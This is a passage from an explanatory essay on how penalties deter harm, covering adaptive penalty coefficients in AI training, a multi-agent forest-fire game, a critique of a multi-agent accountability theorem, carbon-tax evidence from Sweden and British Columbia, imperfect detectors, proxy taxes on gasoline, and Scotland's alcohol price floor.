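and never lets it fall below zero. If harm is 1, the limit is 0.5 and the step size is 0.3, the coefficient rises by 0.15 per step for as long as the violation lasts. When harm drops below the limit, the coefficient falls again.

This simple rule fails on the trigonometric example. An agent that always chose the best x would jump from one end to the other each time the coefficient crossed 1. When Ramirez and colleagues trained x gradually, it either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at an end. They fixed this by making the coefficient depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total, which is equivalent to adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The total penalty is then no longer a straight line on the graph, so the agent can settle at a point in the middle of the curve. With a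 limit of 0.5, π/6 becomes a stable choice once the weight on half the squared violation exceeds about 1.54. The modified rule found the right answer at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

The simple rule was enough for the small classifier. It reached the 70% target with 15 of the 20 step sizes tested, with 84% accuracy, and the coefficient settled at 1.83. A fixed coefficient of 1.83 might have done equally well, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 could have found one that worked. The adaptive rule's advantage here was finding the coefficient in a single run.

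The extra computing time was small, about 5% for this classifier and under 2% for the digit network. The larger drawbacks are that the modified rule has more settings to tune and that training can still oscillate or diverge, especially when the trainer estimates the harm from small batches of data. A model that meets the limit on its training data may also exceed it in use. If an agent can't reduce its harm, the coefficient keeps growing, which is a useful warning sign but wouldn't help a population like SWARM's.

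### Fines on planting trees

When many agents interact, each one's gain from harm depends on what the others do, so a fine that is too small to deter harm in one situation can be more than enough in another.

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) simulated a forest of 128 × 128 cells, divided into equal square plots with one player per plot. Each player chose which of its cells to plant. Lightning then struck one cell, and if that cell held a tree, the fire burned every tree connected to it. Each player tried to maximize the number of its own trees that survived, minus any planting costs. A tree that joins two clusters exposes both to the same fire, but its owner considers only the risk to its own trees.

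The researchers then charged players a fine for each tree and measured the effect on the number of surviving trees, without counting the fine itself as a loss. They approximated the equilibrium by letting players repeatedly improve their plots in response to one another. With 4, 16 or 64 players, the fine never helped and sometimes reduced the number of surviving trees. With one player per cell, a small fine helped a lot and larger fines added little. The fine did not quite achieve the best possible result in either case.

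The fine on planting likely failed with few players because they were already planting too little. An owner of a large plot bears much of the fire risk from its own trees, so it leaves gaps as firebreaks. Several owners protecting themselves separately left more gaps than a single owner of the whole forest would have, and the fine encouraged even more gaps.

Owners who each have a single cell have the opposite problem. If planting is free, they all plant, and every lightning strike burns the entire forest. But a tree that is certain to burn is worth nothing to its owner, so even a tiny fine makes it better to leave the cell empty.

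A simpler version of the game shows how precise a fine may have to be. The cells form a single row, and lightning is equally likely to strike any of them. Vorobeychik and colleagues derive a formula for the best arrangement, which for 16,384 cells and free planting gives runs of about 127 trees separated by single gaps. Suppose each cell has its own owner and a surviving tree is worth 1. An owner who fills a gap joins two runs into one of 255 trees, and the new tree survives with probability 1 − 255/16,384, or 0.984. A tree in an ordinary run of 127 survives with probability 0.992. A fine below 0.984 therefore doesn't stop owners from filling the gaps, while a fine above 0.992 makes owners give up trees that should stay. Only a fine between those two values sustains the best arrangement, because it applies to every tree, not just those that join two runs.

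### A formula for the minimum penalty

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, tries to calculate how large a penalty has to be in a system of many learning agents. In the proposed scheme, a detector watches for harmful patterns of behavior. When it raises an alarm, the system gives each agent a responsibility score between 0 and 1 and subtracts λ times that score from the agent's reward for the next H steps. The main theorem states that if λH exceeds g, the most that an adversary can gain per step, then the long-run share of steps with violations is at most

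αH / (λH − g),

where α is the rate of false alarms that the designer will accept.

The theorem assumes that the network loses at most 20% of the event records and delivers the rest within three steps. It also assumes that each agent communicates with a limited number of others, that the agents' policies change more and more slowly, and that the supervisor's budget is larger than the adversary's gain.

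Rearranging the bound gives a minimum penalty of g/H + α/η to keep violations below a target share η. With g = 1, H = 25, α = 0.05 and a target of 20%, that is 0.29. The paper's own formula, (g + αH)/(Hη), gives 0.45, which is larger than necessary because it also divides g by the target, a step that doesn't follow from the theorem. The bound is uninformative unless the penalty λ is greater than α + g/H, because below that it allows violations on every step.

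The theorem has deeper problems than this slip. Its condition compares H steps of penalties with a single step of gain, but the proof requires the penalty to exceed the gain on each step, which in this example means a λ above 1. The condition also leaves out the responsibility score, although an agent with a score of 0.1 receives only a tenth of the penalty λ. The bound also falls to zero as α does. Taken literally, this means that a detector that never raised an alarm would guarantee no violations. A usable formula would have to include the chance that the detector catches a real violation, as Becker's does.

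The experiments don't support relying on penalties either. In a game where agents shared a limited resource and broke the rules by taking too much, ten agents given ordinary training had a violation rate of 0.520. Adding only the penalties didn't change the rate, and an adaptive Lagrangian penalty lowered it only to 0.519. Patching the agents' policies to block the forbidden actions reduced it to 0.411, and the full system, with both penalties and patches, did no better. Results with 50 and 100 agents were similar, although in a second game, where agents contributed to a common fund, the Lagrangian penalty did reduce the violation rate among 50 agents from 0.311 to 0.294.

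Alqithami concludes that penalties proportional to responsibility are enough to limit violations, but in the resource game they had no measurable effect on their own. The penalties may have been smaller than the gain from taking too much, or the agents may not have had enough training to respond to them.

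## What environmental taxes show about response and incidence

Simulations like Alqithami's can't show how often penalties fail in the real world. Governments have taxed pollution for decades, and economists have measured the results. The best-studied penalty is a price on carbon dioxide (CO2). Some governments tax each tonne that polluters emit. Others run an emissions trading system, in which they issue a limited number of permits that polluters can buy and sell.

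Economists want to know how much an environmental tax reduces the taxed activity and who ends up paying it, which they call its incidence. Both depend on elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price rises by 1%. If gasoline demand has an elasticity of −0.3, a 10% price rise cuts gasoline use by about 3%. The formulas below drop the minus sign from the demand elasticity.

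### Who pays, and how far the activity falls

Suppose a good sells at a price P and the government adds a small tax t per unit. If the price buyers pay rises by b and the amount sellers keep per unit falls by a, then a + b = t.

Let e be the elasticity of demand and s the elasticity of supply. Buyers cut their purchases by the fraction e × b/P, and sellers cut their output by s × a/P. Purchases must equal sales, so e × b = s × a. Solving the two equations gives

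- buyers' share of the tax = s / (s + e)
- sellers' share of the tax = e / (s + e)
- fractional fall in quantity = (t/P) × e × s / (e + s).

The side of the market that responds less to price pays more of the tax. This split is the same whether the government collects the tax from buyers or sellers, because the derivation doesn't depend on which side it collects from. The factor e × s / (e + s) is smaller than both e and s, so the quantity barely changes if either side of the market is inelastic.

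The table applies these formulas to a good that costs 10 before a tax of 1.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Buyers pay | Sellers keep | Fall in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.91 | 9.91 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 10.33 | 9.33 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10.05 | 9.05 | 1.0% |
| 2 | unlimited | 11.00 | 10.00 | 20% |

In a market of 1,000 units, sales fall to about 991 with the inelastic demand in the first row, and the tax raises about 991. With the elastic demand in the second row, sales fall to about 933. A government would prefer to tax the first market if it mainly wants revenue, and the second if it wants less of the activity.

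The formulas are exact only for very small taxes, and they assume competitive markets. They also describe only how much of the good people buy and sell. If the tax is on emissions, producers may be able to cut emissions without producing less, as the factories on the lake could by treating their waste.

### Passing a tax on to buyers

An environmental tax can reduce the quantity sold even if companies pass it on to their customers, as critics often say they will. In the last row of the table, buyers pay the entire tax and the quantity falls the most. In the row above it, buyers pay only 5% of the tax, and the quantity hardly falls because sellers keep producing at a lower price. If oil companies absorbed all of a gasoline tax, the price at the pump would not change and drivers would have no reason to drive less.

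Even when buyers don't respond to a higher price, a tax can change how producers make the good. In *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, Fabra and Reguant (2014) found that power companies in the Spanish wholesale electricity market passed on almost all of their emissions costs under the European Union's emissions trading system. They attribute this to frequent auctions and very inelastic demand, which gave companies little reason to absorb the cost. The companies had received most of their permits for free, but they could sell any they didn't use, so each tonne they emitted still cost them the price of a permit.

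Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant emits 0.4. A charge of €20 per tonne costs the coal plant €18 per megawatt-hour and the gas plant €8. If the gas plant sets the market price and passes on its whole cost, every plant receives €8 more per megawatt-hour. The gas plant then breaks even on the charge, the coal plant is €10 worse off, and a wind farm is €8 better off.

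The penalty difference between coal and gas is €10 whether or not the companies pass the charge on. Every producer gets the same higher price, so the increase doesn't protect the dirtier ones from their cleaner competitors. But the charge will change little if the cleaner plants have no spare capacity. The coal plant then keeps running, and consumers who can't easily use less electricity pay more for it.

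### Why the response to fuel prices grows

Burning a litre of gasoline releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, so a tax can reduce emissions from gasoline only if people burn less of it. In the short run, they cut back only a little when the price rises. The short-run price elasticity of demand in the United States was about −0.3 until 2014 and has been about −0.2 since 2016. In Australia's large cities it was about −0.11 between 2010 and 2017. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, the common view that gasoline demand is inelastic comes from surveys published before 2000, and some later studies suggested that demand had become even less elastic.

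The response is usually larger in the long run. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, cite earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) which found that a 1% increase in fuel prices eventually cuts fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85%. The lower end of this range may be more reliable. *Demand for gasoline is more price-inelastic than commonly thought*, another meta-analysis, found that researchers rarely report estimates that are near zero or that imply gasoline use rises with price. As a result, the average published estimates of both the short-run and long-run responses are about twice as large as they should be.

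A driver facing a higher fuel price can skip a few trips this week. Over several years, the same driver can buy a smaller or electric car or move closer to work, and the city can add bus lines. Better substitutes raise the value of the harmless alternative, which shrinks the private gain from burning fuel. A tax that was too small to change the driver's behavior at first may therefore become large enough later, even if the rate stays the same.

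### Sweden's carbon tax

Sweden added a 25% value-added tax (VAT) to gasoline and diesel in 1990 and introduced a carbon tax of $30 per tonne of CO2 in 1991. It raised the carbon tax to $44 by 2000 and $109 by 2004.

*Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2017) measures the effect of these taxes by estimating what Swedish transport emissions would have been without them. It uses the synthetic control method, which compares Sweden with a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen to make the average resemble Sweden as closely as possible before the taxes began. Of the 14 candidate countries, Denmark received a weight of 38%, Belgium 20% and New Zealand 18%, with most of the rest going to Greece, the United States and Switzerland. Over the 30 years before the taxes, the emissions of this "synthetic Sweden" differed from the real country's by less than 2% on average.

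From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's actual emissions were on average 10.9% lower than those of synthetic Sweden. Leaving out one comparison country at a time gave estimates from 8.8% to 13.0%. Andersson also repeated the analysis for each of the other countries as if it had introduced the taxes. None diverged from its synthetic version as sharply as Sweden did, relative to how closely the two had matched before. With 15 countries in the test, Sweden would come first by chance one time in 15, which is fairly strong evidence but falls short of the usual one-in-20 standard. *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson 2019), the published version of the study, reports the same decline of almost 11%.

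Swedish drivers paid practically the whole fuel tax. In monthly data, a 1-krona rise in fuel taxes raised the pump price by 1.00 krona, with a margin of error of 0.20. Emissions fell because sellers passed the tax on to drivers.

The 10.9% includes the effect of the VAT. To separate the two taxes, Andersson used 42 years of data on Swedish gasoline consumption to estimate how drivers responded to each part of the price. The elasticity was −0.51 for the price without the carbon tax and −1.57 for the carbon tax. From these estimates, he attributes a 6.3% reduction to the carbon tax alone. Drivers might respond more strongly to a tax because tax increases make the news and tend to last, while oil prices go up and down.

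Later events cast some doubt on the threefold difference. Between 2000 and 2005, Sweden more than doubled the carbon tax but cut an older energy tax on fuel, which left the total tax about the same. If drivers responded three times as strongly to the carbon tax, this change should have reduced emissions considerably, but the gap between Sweden and synthetic Sweden widened only from 11.5% to 12.5%. Andersson attributes the shortfall to the energy tax cut, but his model treats the energy tax as part of the ordinary price, to which drivers respond weakly, so the cut can explain only part of the shortfall.

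Yu (2024) repeated the analysis with a smaller set of comparison countries and found that carbon taxes had reduced Swedish transport emissions by 7.7%. With the same method, the estimated reduction for Norwegian transport was 2.4%, too small to distinguish from no effect, and the results for Sweden's total emissions were inconclusive. That total includes emissions from many polluters that paid little or no carbon tax. The Swedish government cut the rate for industry to a quarter of the general rate in 1993 because it was worried about foreign competition, and it exempted the fuels that power plants burn.

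### The dispute over British Columbia

British Columbia's carbon tax has fewer exemptions and covers about 70% of the province's greenhouse gas emissions. It began in 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars per tonne and rose to 30 by 2012. *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions* (Pretis, 2022) compares the province with Canada's nine other provinces from 1990 to 2016, allowing for differences in population and economic output. The table shows its estimates for total emissions and for the two largest sectors, with standard errors in parentheses. Stationary combustion includes power plants, heating and manufacturing.

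| Emissions | Share of total | Immediate effect | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 100% | −1% (1) | −5% (4) |
| Transport | 47% | −5% (1) | −19% (3) |
| Stationary combustion | 42% | +2% (1) | +13% (11) |

A 19% cut in transport emissions would lower the province's total by about 9%, but the estimated rise in emissions from stationary combustion would cancel more than half of that. Only the transport effects are statistically significant, so the rise in stationary combustion emissions may not be real.

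The 19% figure is also doubtful. At 30 dollars per tonne, the tax adds 6.7 cents to a litre of gasoline, or 5.6% if a litre costs $1.20. Long-run elasticities of 0.31 to 0.85 would imply a fall of only 2% to 5%. Pretis projected the long-run effect from a model in which 90% of the adjustment in emissions takes about ten years. The data cover only nine years after the tax began, and the model's average reduction over those years would have been about 13%. When Pretis used synthetic control instead, the average was 5%, which agrees better with other evidence on fuel demand.

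Even a 5% reduction is large for the size of the tax compared with Sweden's, since Sweden's tax was much higher. One reason may be that, in the formula for the fall in quantity, the response depends on the tax as a share of the price, t/P, and Swedish drivers already paid heavy fuel taxes. In 2008, gasoline excise taxes were 120 US cents per litre in Sweden and 32 in Canada, so an extra cent raised the price by a smaller percentage in Sweden.

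Economists disagree about the effect of British Columbia's carbon tax on total emissions. Metcalf (2019) found a marginally significant reduction. Pretis argues that this result disappears after correcting for either the correlation between one year's emissions and the next or the small number of provinces. He also used a program to search for sudden drops in emissions without giving it the dates of any policies. It found drops in total emissions in three other provinces, which he traces to a mill closure and changes in electricity generation, but it did not detect a drop from the carbon tax. However, the method works best on abrupt changes, and British Columbia phased in its tax over four years.

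Pretis concludes that existing carbon taxes are probably too low to have had much effect. His data are too imprecise to establish this, because the 95% confidence interval for the long-run effect on total emissions runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 4%. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues pooled the studies of British Columbia and found an average reduction of 5.4%, almost the same as his central estimate. So the two papers differ more on how certain the reduction is than on its size.

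Pretis cites research showing that the tax also led some consumers to switch from gasoline to diesel cars, which increased local air pollution.

### Carbon leakage

A tax can also push an activity to places where the tax doesn't apply. Austria lowered its fuel taxes in 1999, the year Germany and Italy raised theirs, and truck drivers crossing Europe filled their tanks in Austria. By 2005, Austrian diesel sales were 150% higher than a decade earlier. Luxembourg has long had lower fuel taxes than its neighbors, and its fuel consumption per person is five to eight times theirs. Andersson therefore left Austria and Luxembourg out of his comparison group.

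When a carbon price in one place raises emissions elsewhere, economists call it carbon leakage. They measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. If a tax cuts 100 tonnes at home and leakage is 13%, emissions elsewhere rise by 13 tonnes and global emissions fall by 87 tonnes, while at 100% leakage global emissions would not fall at all.

The OECD's *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024) estimates that leakage through international trade averages 13%. The underlying study, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, covers aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Countries with higher carbon prices imported more, but the study found no evidence that they switched to dirtier suppliers.

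Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025) found a similar average leakage rate of 14% in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was only about 3%, so leakage was minor in most cases and severe in a few. Rates were higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Unlike the earlier study, theirs found that carbon taxes and emissions trading also made imports more carbon-intensive.

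These rates might not stay so low if carbon prices rose. The plants in the 140-country study faced an average carbon price of only $1.40 per tonne in 2015 and $11 at the end of 2021. Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German Environment Agency, attributes the limited evidence of leakage to low carbon prices and to government measures to prevent it. It also notes that companies can't easily relocate their plants.

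However, companies can build their next plant somewhere else. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, found evidence that investment had moved in response to emissions trading in the EU and China. It also found leakage through electricity trade between US states, but mixed results for trade in goods. Since factories last for decades, leakage through investment may take a long time to show up in emissions.

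Measures against leakage can weaken the penalty. Sweden's lower rate gave industry less reason to leave, but also less reason to cut its emissions. A government can instead keep the penalty on domestic producers and extend it to foreign ones by charging importers for the emissions from making their goods.

Leakage can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose two regions each emit 100 tonnes, and a tax in one shifts production responsible for 5 tonnes of emissions to the other. The taxed region now emits 95 tonnes and its neighbor emits 105. A researcher who uses the neighbor as the comparison would conclude that the tax had cut emissions by almost 10%, although the total is still 200 tonnes.

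### Results from 21 carbon prices

The broadest evidence comes from Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues. They screened 16,748 articles and found 80 that estimated the effect of a carbon price after it had begun, by comparing actual emissions with an estimate of emissions without the price. The 80 articles cover 21 carbon prices and contain 483 usable estimates. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the price (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 11.9%). Seventeen of the 21 carbon prices had statistically significant reductions of 5% to 21%.

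The researchers judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, often because of a poorly chosen comparison group, but removing these studies hardly changed the average. Correcting for publication bias changed it more. When they kept only the estimates with enough statistical power to detect an effect reliably, about 30% of the total, the average reduction fell to 6.8% and the range across carbon prices became 4% to 15%.

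Higher prices were not associated with larger reductions. The table shows the average price during the years studied and the estimated effect before correction for publication bias.

| Carbon price | Average price per tonne | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants in northeastern US states | $3 | −21% |
| Chinese pilot trading systems | under $8 | −13.1% |
| EU emissions trading system | $20 | −7.3% |
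| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | −5.4% |

Raising a carbon price may still do some good. About 91% of the price variation in the data is between carbon pricing schemes and only 9% is within a single scheme, so the comparison mostly reflects differences between places. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that cutting emissions costs less in China and that even a low price there signaled to companies that the government was serious about climate policy. In the United States, the carbon price arrived at about the same time as cheap shale gas, which gave power companies an attractive substitute for coal. Leakage through electricity trade may also have inflated the US estimate, since the studies compare participating states with states that had no carbon price.

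How much a given price reduces pollution depends on how many polluters are already close to switching. The few available studies find that, within a single place, raising the price again reduces pollution further.

Studies that covered more years also found larger effects, by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional year. This fits the evidence that responses to fuel prices grow over time, but supports it only weakly, because most of the studies assume a constant effect and some carbon prices rose during the longer periods.

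The percentages don't always apply to a whole economy. The EU's trading system covers 38% of the EU's emissions, so if the 7.3% reduction applies only to those, it amounts to about 2.8% of the total. *Estimating the CO2 emission and revenue effects of carbon pricing*, an OECD study, projects that even a price of about €1,000 per tonne by the late 2030s would not bring emissions to net zero without other policies.

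Not everyone accepts the meta-analysis. A later working paper with Jörg Ankel-Peters as corresponding author discusses the meta-analysis's statistical power and describes the effectiveness of carbon pricing as still controversial. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports moderate but statistically significant emissions reductions, but it repeats the 10.4% figure from Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, so it is only partly independent evidence. More than 50 existing carbon prices have never been evaluated, and they may have worked less well than those that researchers chose to study.

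Even so, most of the carbon prices that researchers have evaluated did lower emissions, and the average reduction remains clearly above zero after correction for publication bias. Penalties can therefore change behavior, but the size of the effect varies so much that a result from one place is a poor guide to what the same charge would do elsewhere.

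## Penalties that fall on harmful and harmless actions alike

A gasoline tax targets CO2 accurately because every litre burned releases about the same amount. Most penalties are less precise because regulators and AI trainers have to rely on inspections, automated detectors or taxes on related goods, which penalize some harmless actions and miss some harmful ones.

### Detection and false alarms

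Suppose a detector flags harmful actions at a rate t and harmless ones at a rate f, and each flag costs the agent L. The agent expects to pay tL for a harmful action and fL for a harmless one, so the penalty difference is

L(t − f).

Suppose a penalty of L = 10 falls on harmful actions with probability t = 0.6 and on harmless ones with probability f = 0.5. The expected penalty is then 6 for a harmful action and 5 for a harmless one, a difference of only 1. An agent that gains more than 1 by choosing the harmful action will still choose it, while agents that do no harm lose an average of 5 each time they act.

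A larger penalty deters more harm, but it also costs harmless agents more. To outweigh a gain of g, L has to exceed g/(t − f). Multiplying that by f gives the expected cost of a harmless action:

g / (t/f − 1).

The size of the penalty therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, and the burden on harmless agents depends on the ratio of those rates. The table shows the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 3.

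| t | f | Penalty needed | Cost of a harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no penalty works | – |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.60 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 50% to 10% helps harmless agents far more than raising the detection rate from 60% to 90%. A detector that catches only 6% of harm can be as fair as one that catches 60%, but it needs a penalty ten times as large, which many agents couldn't pay.

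Agents can also respond by quitting. Suppose the harmless activity is worth 4 to an agent, the harmful one is worth 7, and staying out is worth 0. With L = 10 and the rates in the table's second row, the harmful activity still yields 1 but the harmless one yields −1, so only agents willing to do harm stay. Above a penalty of about 11.7, the harmful activity also yields less than staying out, and everyone leaves. The penalty would have to exceed 30 for the harmless activity to be better than the harmful one. If agents can adjust how much they do, they do less of everything, as learning agents might under SWARM's charge on good interactions.

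The share of flags that are correct is a poor guide to deterrence. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a detector with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 flags 90 harmful actions and 990 harmless ones. About 92% of the penalties fall on harmless actions, yet the expected penalty is still 0.8L higher for a harmful action than for a harmless one. The mistaken penalties do harm by causing harmless agents to quit.

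A rebate can keep agents from quitting. If the authority pays every active agent fL per action, the rebate offsets harmless agents' penalties on average, while harmful agents still lose L(t − f). In the example, a penalty of 31 with a rebate of 15.5 leaves the harmless activity worth 4 and the harmful one worth 3.9, so agents switch. The authority has to know the false-alarm rate f, and agents have to be able to survive an unlucky run of penalties. The false alarms also have to be random, because a flat rebate doesn't make up for the penalties of a harmless agent that the detector flags every time.

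### Clean and dirty cars under one gasoline tax

A tax on a proxy, meaning something that tends to accompany the harm, consistently charges some people too much or too little for the harm they cause. Burning a gallon of gasoline in an old car can release far more nitrogen oxides and other local pollutants than burning it in a new one, but both drivers pay the same gasoline tax.

Suppose one car does 1 unit of harm per gallon and another does 9, and their owners respond equally to price. The deadweight loss is the value society loses when people burn too much or too little fuel. It grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the harm, because a wider gap distorts the use of more gallons and raises the average loss on each. With no tax, the gaps are 1 and 9, and their squares add up to 82. The best single tax is 5 per gallon, which leaves two gaps of 4. Their squares add up to 32,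 so 39% of the loss remains. The loss from the clean car rises from 1 to 16, because its owner now drives too little.

Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best single gasoline tax would remove less than a third of the deadweight loss from local pollution by cars in California. Their 2013 working paper, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, explains that they measured this by comparing the miles cars were driven between state emissions inspections with the price of gasoline over the same period. The inspections, from 1998 to 2008, recorded each car's exhaust and odometer reading.

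Drivers of dirty cars responded more to fuel costs. A 10% increase in fuel cost per mile cut driving by 2.9% in the quarter of cars with the highest nitrogen oxide emissions, and had almost no effect in the cleanest quarter. The dirtiest quarter emitted about ten times as much per mile as the cleanest. Some of the difference in response arose because dirty cars were older and had poorer owners, and because some households with two cars switched to the more efficient one. Much of the difference remained after Knittel and Sandler accounted for these factors.

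This pattern makes a gasoline tax more useful than average emissions would suggest. Per gallon saved, the health benefits were about 90% larger than they would have been if drivers of clean and dirty cars had responded alike. The pattern also raises the best single tax rate, which gives more weight to the drivers who respond. In 1998 that rate was 86 cents per gallon, while the average harm was 61 cents.

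Even so, most of the loss remained. The table shows the averages for 1998 to 2008. All the taxes except the first allow for differences in how drivers respond.

| Tax on gasoline | Deadweight loss remaining |
|---|---|
| One rate, equal to average harm | 72.8% |
| Best single rate | 69.8% |
| A rate for each county | 65.3% |
| A rate for each vehicle age | 34.0% |
| A rate for each county and age | 27.4% |

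A few very dirty cars raise the average harm, so a tax set at that average overcharges more than 72% of vehicles. Knittel and Sandler prove that if the logarithm of harm per gallon follows a bell curve with variance σ², the best single tax leaves a fraction 1 − e^(−σ²) of the loss in place. For California σ² was about 1.47, which gives 77%, fairly close to the simulated 70%. If the dirtiest 1% of cars were taken off the road, the tax would remove 38% of the loss instead of 30%.

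An earlier estimate was much more favorable. In *Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) calculated that a gasoline tax alone could achieve 62% of the gain from an ideal emissions tax, and that adding taxes on engine size and vehicle age would raise this to 71%. They had to approximate emissions by matching a small set of inspections to a survey of household spending. Knittel and Sandler had measurements from millions of individual cars, including the extreme polluters, so their lower figure is probably more accurate for California.

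### Measuring how well a proxy tracks harm

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, offer a simple way to judge a proxy before taxing it. They fit a straight line that predicts each product's harm from the quantity the policy would tax. The line's R² is the share of the variation in harm that it explains. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the possible welfare gain that the best tax on the proxy would achieve.

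The gain is measured from a flat tax equal to the average harm, whereas Knittel and Sandler measure it from no tax. In the two-car example, the flat tax of 5 removes 61% of the original loss but has an R² of zero because it is the same for both cars.

In a 2018 working paper, Jacobsen and colleagues apply the method to several policies, including electricity prices, which are meant to match the changing cost of generation.

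| Basis of the charge | What it should track | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Old fuel-economy tests | Newer, more accurate tests | above 0.97 |
| A car model's fuel economy | Its average lifetime CO2 emissions | 0.29 |
| Peak and off-peak hours | Hourly cost of electricity | 0.04 |
| Hour, weekday and month combined | Hourly cost of electricity | 0.43 |

Replacing the old fuel-economy tests would gain little because their errors were small compared with the differences between cars. Fuel economy itself is a much worse proxy for lifetime emissions because some models last far longer than others. It explained only 18% of the variation in lifetime emissions among cars and 12% among light trucks. For vehicles of the 1990 model year, the best charge tied to fuel economy would have gained about $0.8 billion, compared with $3.5 billion for a charge that also reflected how long each model lasts. A gasoline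 tax avoids this problem because the owner of a long-lived car keeps paying it, so it is an accurate charge for CO2, although it is a poor one for local pollution.

R² equals the share of the gain only if demand is roughly linear in price and cars that buyers see as close substitutes don't have similar errors in their tax. Jacobsen and colleagues checked the second condition by simulating other patterns of substitution. The share of the gain for 1990 vehicles stayed between 0.19 and 0.27, close to the R² of 0.24.

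### Heavy drinkers and the price of alcohol

Drivers of California's dirtiest cars responded most to price, which made up for some of the tax's imprecision. The most harmful drinkers, however, might respond least to the price of alcohol. Drinking harms others through health care costs, drunk driving and violence. One more drink probably does more harm when a heavy drinker has it, but a flat tax charges every drinker the same amount per drink.

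Manning and colleagues, in *The demand for alcohol* (1995), used a 1983 survey of Americans to compare light, moderate and heavy drinkers. Light and heavy drinkers both responded much less to price than moderate drinkers did, and the researchers could not rule out that price had no effect on the very heaviest. *Behavioral Economics and the Demand for Alcohol* also found, using a later survey of young Americans, that heavy drinkers responded less to price than moderate drinkers did. If this is right, a flat tax mostly reduces the drinking that does the least harm.

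In May 2018, Scotland banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50 pence per unit. (A UK unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, and a bottle of wine contains about ten units.) *Price Floors and Externality Correction* (Griffith, O'Connell and Smith, 2021) compared the shopping records of 2,972 Scottish households with those of 29,496 households in England, which had no price floor. The 5% of households that had bought the most alcohol cut their purchases by 15%, or about six units per adult per week. Purchases by the 70% that had bought the least did not change significantly.

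These results don't directly contradict the American surveys. Heavy drinkers bought more of the cheapest products, some of which doubled in price, so they faced a larger price increase than light drinkers did. A modest response to a large increase can produce a 15% cut. The floor is also more selective than a flat tax, which affects every unit sold. Data in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) imply that raising the floor to 60 pence would affect about 58% of the units that the heaviest group of drinkers buy and 28% of those that moderate drinkers buy.

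The size of the effect is less certain. Griffith and colleagues found an 11% drop in purchases for drinking at home, but other evaluations that Holmes and colleagues cite put the fall in total sales at 3.0% to 3.5%. Home drinking accounts for about three-quarters of UK alcohol consumption, which explains only part of the gap. *An evaluation of the impact of a national Minimum Unit Price* (Mohan, 2024) followed 17,208 people in Scotland and England and found a 5.3% fall in the number of drinks per occasion, but no significant change in drinking at hazardous or harmful levels. The survey relied on self-reported drinking, and its second round overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic.

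This evidence doesn't settle whether people dependent on alcohol respond to the price floor. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people*, interviewed 706 people in treatment for drinking. Before the floor, those in Scotland drank an average of 188 units a week, far more than the heavy shoppers in the household data. The share paying less than 50 pence per unit fell from 60.6% to 6.3% within nine months, but the Scottish group's drinking didn't change significantly compared with England. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% fall, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also recruited only people in treatment, so they would have missed anyone who cut back enough not to need it.

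However, according to evaluations that Holmes and colleagues cite, the price floor reduced deaths wholly due to alcohol by 13.4%, and Mohan reports a 23% reduction in deaths from alcohol dependence. Holmes, who also worked on the treatment study, argues that deaths could fall this quickly only if people who were already ill drank less. That is a reasonable inference, so at least some of the heaviest drinkers probably drank less, though others may not have.

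Scotland raised its minimum price for alcohol to 65 pence per unit in September 2024. SHAAP's *Scottish Health Action on Alcohol Problems welcomes fall in alcohol deaths* (2026) reports that alcohol-specific deaths fell from 1,185 in 2024 to 1,152 in 2025. A single year's change is not enough to establish what caused the fall.

### Impact penalties and doing nothing

AI researchers ran into the problem of broad penalties when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. A designer can't list everything a household robot shouldn't break, so several researchers proposed penalizing agents for any large change to their surroundings.

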